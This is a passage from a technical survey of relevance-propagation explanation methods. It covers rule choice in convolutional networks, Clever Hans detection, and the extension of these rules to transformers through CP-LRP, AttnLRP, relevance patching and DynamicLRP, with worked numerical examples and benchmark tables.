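Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, whereas changing the answer made no visible difference. About ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale when the question changed as when the answer did. The question has this effect because it enters the network before the later layers and changes the activations that feed them. The network divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of positions, and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. During training, this encoding comes to match the encoding of the objects the question refers to, so pairs that contain the right object respond more strongly. The z+ rule uses those activations, although it doesn't use the weights that turn them into an answer.

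Both results hold, and together they show that a map can pass a test with a known answer even if it doesn't depend on what the last layers compute. The outline marks where the information for answering the question is, and the z+ map highlights that region. But the map would look the same if someone retrained the last layers to answer "cube" whenever the object is a sphere. The evidence also covers only one rule, so it doesn't support composites. Any such benchmark could also compare the maps for two answers.

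Sixt and Landgraf accept that composites respond to the class, but point out that the class changes the brightness of whole regions and hardly affects their fine detail, as in the randomization tests of mixed rules. If the last convolutional grid has 8 × 8 positions, the class in effect sets 64 brightness levels on the same underlying picture.

### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known practical success of relevance propagation is the discovery of a fault in a classifier trained on Pascal VOC. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that relevance maps for the class "horse" highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the car as a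 horse. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically, so the case shows that relevance maps are useful but doesn't test a composite for convolutional networks.

Such faults are called Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find them without looking at thousands of maps. SpRAy clusters the relevance maps for a class. If the maps in one cluster all highlight the same corner, this suggests that the classifier uses a separate strategy for those pictures.

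The horse case is convincing because the researchers changed the tag and observed the prediction. From the heatmap alone, they could not have ruled out that the classifier was using the tag to cancel noise. The tag was also easy to spot in a heatmap because it was small, separate from the animal and always in a similar place. An artefact such as a colour cast covers the whole image, including the object, so a heatmap would show it much less clearly.

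Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined how well such faults can be found and corrected when data are scarce. They built datasets in which an irrelevant feature almost always accompanied one class, in both the training and validation images. They compared five ways of correcting a classifier that had learned to rely on this feature. Four of the methods require images to be grouped by whether they break the usual pattern, as horses without a tag do. Delzer and Bender tested these four with the true groups and again with groups found by SpRAy.

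The methods that use explanations generally corrected the classifiers better than the others. But SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern, which is when a classifier is most likely to learn the wrong feature. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need the groups. It generates altered images that change the classifier's decision and adds them to the training data. Relevance maps therefore seem better suited to flagging a conspicuous artefact as suspicious than to sorting a dataset reliably enough for automatic repair.

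### Choosing the rules and choosing the explanation

Even the two-input network, f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at x = (2, 1), leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose the basic rule at the output gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and −1, and only the rule for the first layer is left to choose:

| Rule at the first layer | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 1 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
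| z+ | 1 | 0 |
| w² | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Each of the five pairs adds up to the output. The flat rule matches the Shapley values here only by coincidence, since it gives both inputs equal scores whatever the network computes. With the γ rule, the score of x1 is 2γ/(1 + 2γ), so a user can give x1 any share p between 0 and 1 by setting γ = p / (2(1 − p)). For a share of 0.9, γ is 4.5.

VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so choosing among five rules at each layer would give about 150 billion composites, even before varying the rules' parameters. Many of them would produce similar maps, but the method provides no criterion for choosing among them. Deep Taylor decomposition doesn't provide one either, since it can be used to justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf describe the usual reasons for assigning particular rules to particular layers as vague.

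*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026) measured how much the rule in one layer can affect the attributions. It used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion and is often used as a simple model of the weather. A network with three hidden layers learned to predict the system's state a short time ahead with almost perfect accuracy. The researchers applied the ε rule to every layer, then replaced it in the second-to-last layer with either the γ rule or the z+ rule. Across 500 states, the ε and γ versions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. With the z+ rule in that one layer, the correlation fell to 0.68, and to 0.50 when the signs of the scores were ignored.

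The study attributes the difference to the rules' different root points, so choosing a rule also means choosing what the scores are measured against. When the study compared the scores with references calculated from the Lorenz equations, the z+ version again agreed less well. This doesn't prove that the z+ rule is wrong, because the matching reference multiplies each variable by a derivative and so favours rules that resemble gradient × input. The study still gives sound practical advice against using the z+ rule for predictions that can go up or down, since their explanations should include opposing influences. It considers the rule a natural choice for a network that estimates radar reflectivity, which is never negative.

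One way to limit the user's freedom in choosing rules is to base the choice on measurements. Pahde and colleagues tune γ for each layer, searching for values that score well on tests of explanation quality. This replaces personal taste with a stated criterion, but the tests partly conflict, so the explanation now depends on which test the user chooses. Using the same test to select and evaluate the composite also makes the results too optimistic. Another way is to use a rule with no parameters to tune, such as R-LRP, for which Nyiri and Gibaru list this as an advantage. But a rule without parameters can still divide relevance incorrectly, and the user still has to decide to use it.

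*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review of more than 100 studies of tissue images, recommends that researchers report the propagation rules they used. It also recommends showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method side by side and describing where their results differ. It suggests testing whether a highlighted region matters by blurring it or filling it in with neighbouring tissue rather than covering it with a black square, which creates an artefact that no real slide contains.

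Reporting the rules lets others repeat the calculation, but it doesn't reveal how many composites the researchers tried before choosing one. Fixing the composite on a separate set of images, before looking at the cases of interest, would prevent them from picking it for the maps it produces on those cases. Including maps from two or three other reasonable composites would show which features of the explanation depend on the choice.

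## Carrying the rules over to transformers

The layers of an image classifier are mostly weighted sums with fixed weights, so a composite only has to specify how to divide each sum's relevance among its inputs. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, and the standard rules for weighted sums and ReLUs don't determine how to divide relevance between the two factors.

### What the new layers compute

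A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) by a vector. Besides weighted sums, its layers use four operations:

- Attention moves information between tokens. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, all computed by weighted sums. Multiplying one token's query by token i's key gives a score s_i, which determines the attention weight p_i. The output is the weighted average Σ_i p_i v_i of the values.
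- The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_k e^(s_k), which are positive and add up to 1.
- Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation: y_i = (x_i − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε).
- Gated activations multiply a value by a gate that also depends on the input. The function SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), for instance, uses the sigmoid σ as its gate. Some language models also multiply two separate branches of a layer.

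In a weighted sum, each term can be attributed to one activation because the weights don't change with the network's input. In a product y = pv, neither factor contributes anything without the other. Both p × ∂y/∂p and v × ∂y/∂v equal pv, so gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor, and the attributions sum to 2y instead of y.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much relevance gradient × input adds or loses in a transformer. For an attention layer with centred scores and token vectors, the relevance below the layer exceeds the relevance above it by

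2 Σ_j Cov_j(s, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

where y_j is the output for token j, and Cov_j is the covariance between the scores s and the token vectors x under j's attention weights. This excess is usually not zero, because the scores are calculated from the same vectors. The factor of 2 appears because a score is itself a product, of a query and a key.

Layer normalization has the opposite problem. Multiplying all its inputs by the same number leaves its outputs almost unchanged, so the relevance nearly vanishes. The fraction that gets through is

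1 − Var[x] / (Var[x] + ε)

which is about one millionth if the variance is 1 and ε is 0.000001. In a transformer trained on handwritten digits, the sums of the gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to explain.

### Treating factors as constants

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating some factors as constants during the backward pass, a method later called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In attention, it treats the weights p_i as fixed, like those of an ordinary layer, and sends all the relevance to the values. In layer normalization, it treats the standard deviation as a constant, which leaves a weighted sum.

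For example, normalizing (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, gives (1, −1). If ε is negligible, the first output is 1 whenever the first input is larger, so its gradient is zero and gradient × input gives (0, 0). If the standard deviation is held at 1, the first output is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, and the scores are (1.5, −0.5).

The same approach works for activation functions such as SiLU. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the two-input example gives f = SiLU(x1) − SiLU(x1 − x2), which is about 1.03 at (2, 1). Gradient × input gives (0.33, 0.93), which sums to about 1.25. Holding the gates constant gives (0.30, 0.73), which sums to the output. With ReLUs, both calculations give (0, 1).

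However, when the attention weights are held constant, queries and keys receive no relevance. A word that affects the output only by directing attention to another word therefore receives no relevance for that effect.

### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give relevance to both factors of a product. Their rule divides the relevance equally, which matches the Shapley values for a zero reference. For p = 0.5 and v = 4, the product is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the methods give:

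| Rule | Attention weight p | Value v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual scores, in the spirit of deep Taylor decomposition:

R(s_i) = s_i × ( R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k) )

This rule is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone, and it doesn't conserve relevance. The stated justification for the loss is that a softmax over N scores of zero still outputs 1/N for each, which resembles a bias, and a bias can absorb relevance.

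A sequence of two tokens shows how much the softmax can absorb:

1. Let the values be 4 and 0 and both scores be 0. The attention weights are then 0.5 each and the output is 2. AttnLRP gives a relevance of 1 to the first value and 1 to its weight. Because the scores are zero, the softmax absorbs all the relevance of the weight.
2. Now raise the first score to 1.1. The weights become about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 3. The first value and its weight each get 1.5.
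3. The first score gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, which the product rule splits equally between the query and the key. The softmax absorbs the other 1.09.

CP-LRP would assign the whole 3 to the first value. AttnLRP assigns it half and can also assign relevance to the tokens that direct attention to it, but it leaves over a third of the output unassigned to any token.

For layer normalization, both methods use the same rule, which treats the standard deviation as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, whereas they expand the softmax around the actual input. They chose zero for layer normalization because expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance. The choice of root point therefore determines the rule, as it does in deep Taylor decomposition.

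### Running the rules as gradient × input

Because the basic rule equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, a program can calculate these scores without a special backward pass. It only has to change the network so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients differ. Deep learning libraries can do this with a "detach" operation, which makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant. For CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the standard deviations, then run ordinary gradient × input.

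Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended this approach to AttnLRP. They replace each product with

y = 0.5 × pv + [0.5 × pv]

where the brackets mark the detached part. The value of y doesn't change, but only half of it produces a gradient. In the example above, the derivative with respect to v falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and multiplying it by v = 4 gives the required 1. The softmax needs no change. On a graphics processor, this version ran nearly twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software for BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, and about 1.6 times as fast for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters.

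*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of AttnLRP on transformers that forecast time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many examples to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that variable.

### How well the two methods find important words

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting with a blank sentence and filling in the words, highest-scored first. They measured the average probability of the correct class as they added words; a higher average means a better ranking. For short film reviews, gradient × input reached 0.847. Changing only the attention rule raised this to 0.855, changing only the layer normalization rule raised it to 0.907, and changing both raised it to 0.908. Making both changes gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from layer normalization, for which CP-LRP and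 AttnLRP use the same rule.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods. In one test, they replaced words or image patches from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. In another, they checked whether the top-scored word in a passage lay within the correct answer to a question.

| Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2 7B, film reviews (area) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
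| LLaMa 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia (area) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ε rule for CP-LRP (area) | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| Vision transformer, γ rule for both (area) | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions (top word correct) | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (top word correct) | 91% | 94% |

In the vision transformer, nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage disappears once CP-LRP also uses the γ rule in its weighted sums, so the attention rule matters much less there than the rule for those sums. AttnLRP's advantage is largest on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to route tokens among several "expert" subnetworks with gated activations. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to the additional nonlinear parts, so it isn't mainly evidence about attention.

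Arras and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AttnLRP, built a test from grammar. A model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the method explains the difference between the two logits. A good explanation should point to the verb's subject. They used 29,000 natural sentences and added a third method, ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit among the outputs of the attention layers and fully connected blocks. It traces the attention part back to the tokens but stops at the fully connected blocks. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject:

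| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

AttnLRP is clearly best on the Llama models but worst of the three decomposition methods on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models consist of similar parts. A result on one family of language models is therefore weak evidence about another. The test also assumes that a model used the subject whenever it chose the right verb form. This is likely for most sentences but not certain for every one.

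*Revisiting LRP*, also from 2025, objects instead that the existing rules don't attribute any of the output to position. Attention by itself has no information about word order, so transformers add it separately. A score for a word alone leaves out what its position contributed.

### The disagreement with leave-one-out scores

A leave-one-out score is the drop in the output when one word is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores as its standard and attributes AttnLRP's departures from them to both of the method's new rules.

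They object that the product rule depends on the order of multiplication. For x1 × x2 × x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. The equal split gives (6, 6, 12) when the product is calculated as (x1x2)x3 and (12, 6, 6) when it is calculated as x1(x2x3). Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases. The rule breaks implementation invariance here only because the program multiplies in two steps. Achtibat and colleagues' formula for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, which would be (8, 8, 8), the Shapley values.

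You et al. also tested this on small attention networks without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Two networks with the same weights multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders, which doesn't change the output, yet the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

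They compared AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax with CP-LRP's on BERT base. On short film reviews, the average correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the averages were 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. Switching to CP-LRP's treatment helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the Taylor expansion misses large effects when the scores are high but similar, because the slope at the current scores is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a word.

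The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, though, because CP-LRP also sends all of a product's relevance to the value instead of half. Either difference could explain the higher correlation. Testing a version that kept the equal split but discarded the attention weights' half would separate the two effects.

Agreement with leave-one-out may also be the wrong goal. When You and colleagues removed words one after another, both in order of relevance and in reverse, the gap between the two curves for short reviews was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.78 for leave-one-out. For longer reviews, the gaps were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14, respectively. Both propagation methods therefore ranked words for joint removal at least as well as leave-one-out did. One likely reason is that leave-one-out can give low scores to redundant words, such as "superb" and "wonderful" in the same review.

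### Estimating the effect of swapping internal activations

Because relevance passes through every neuron on its way to the input, it can also show which internal parts of a model matter. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that contributed to the answer "Arctic" for a prompt about where ice bears live. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The intervention shows that the neurons affect the output, but one example doesn't show how often the relevance scores are right.

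Activation patching measures such effects systematically. It runs a model on one prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from a second prompt, and records the change in the output. Since every component needs its own run, researchers often use attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the output being measured. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with a propagation coefficient, which is the neuron's relevance divided by its activation. They call the result relevance patching.

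The test compared attribution patching and relevance patching on sentences of the form "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to", where the model should continue with A. It used 100 pairs of prompts, made by swapping the two names, and calculated the correlation of each method's estimates with true activation patching. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first and relevance patching second. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output.

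| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Fully connected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
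| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. It did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest model. All the results come from one task with rigid templates, and they don't help to choose between CP-LRP and AttnLRP because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention. The gains come from holding the standard deviations and gates constant and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, from splitting products equally.

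In a second experiment, they looked for the features that Pythia 70M uses to match verbs with subjects. Relevance patching found groups of features that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along the path between the two activations.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the errors of the gradient estimate come from. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

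error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The second derivatives depend on everything between the patched component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Most of the error therefore arises later in the network. Zhang and Wang add the missing term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass, or apply the correction in several smaller steps.

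Suppose a later layer multiplies an activation by itself, so that the output is a², and a is 2 in the original run:

| Estimate | Patch a = 0 | Patch a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −4 | 5 |
| Attribution patching | −8 | 4 |
| Relevance patching, equal split | −4 | 2 |
| Attribution patching with second-order term | −4 | 5 |

The propagation coefficient here is the average slope between zero and the current activation. It is exact if the patch sets the activation to zero, but it can be worse than the gradient for other patches, so relevance patching has no general guarantee of accuracy. But relevance patching also changes the backward steps throughout the rest of the network, so Zhang and Wang's criticism of corrections that use only local curvature doesn't directly apply to it.

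Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail. On the name task, five steps of their own correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects in GPT-2, and from 20% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia 410M, a single step raised the error on this task from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%. The correction helped much less on factual questions, where the error in Gemma 2 9B fell only from 61% to 57%.

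The two studies also measure accuracy differently. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.98 for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where Zhang and Wang still found an 18% error among the top components. Correlation stays the same when all the estimates are too large by the same factor, so relevance patching's high correlations don't show that its estimates are the right size. Guided-AP, a later method by Zhang, Wang and a colleague, makes a few exact patching measurements and uses them to correct the other estimates. The same measurements could be used to check relevance patching.

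### Rules for single operations

Most software for relevance propagation attaches rules to whole layers, so each new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up these layers. Its system, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that a deep learning library records for backpropagation.

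This graph often lacks values that a propagation rule needs. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the library doesn't save a and b, but dividing relevance between them requires both. When values are missing, DynamicLRP creates a "promise", a placeholder for the postponed calculation. It continues along the graph until it finds saved values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the division and passes the relevance on.

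DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, without model-specific code. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between removal curves. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against AttnLRP's 6.0, but needed more memory. However, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in this run and sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention layer, so the comparison doesn't test AttnLRP's softmax rule.

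It is also easier to write a rule for an operation than to write one that divides relevance well. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. Bach and colleagues had rejected this approach because it can give a positive score to a term that lowers the sum. The choice matters in a transformer because every attention layer and every fully connected block adds its output to the residual stream.
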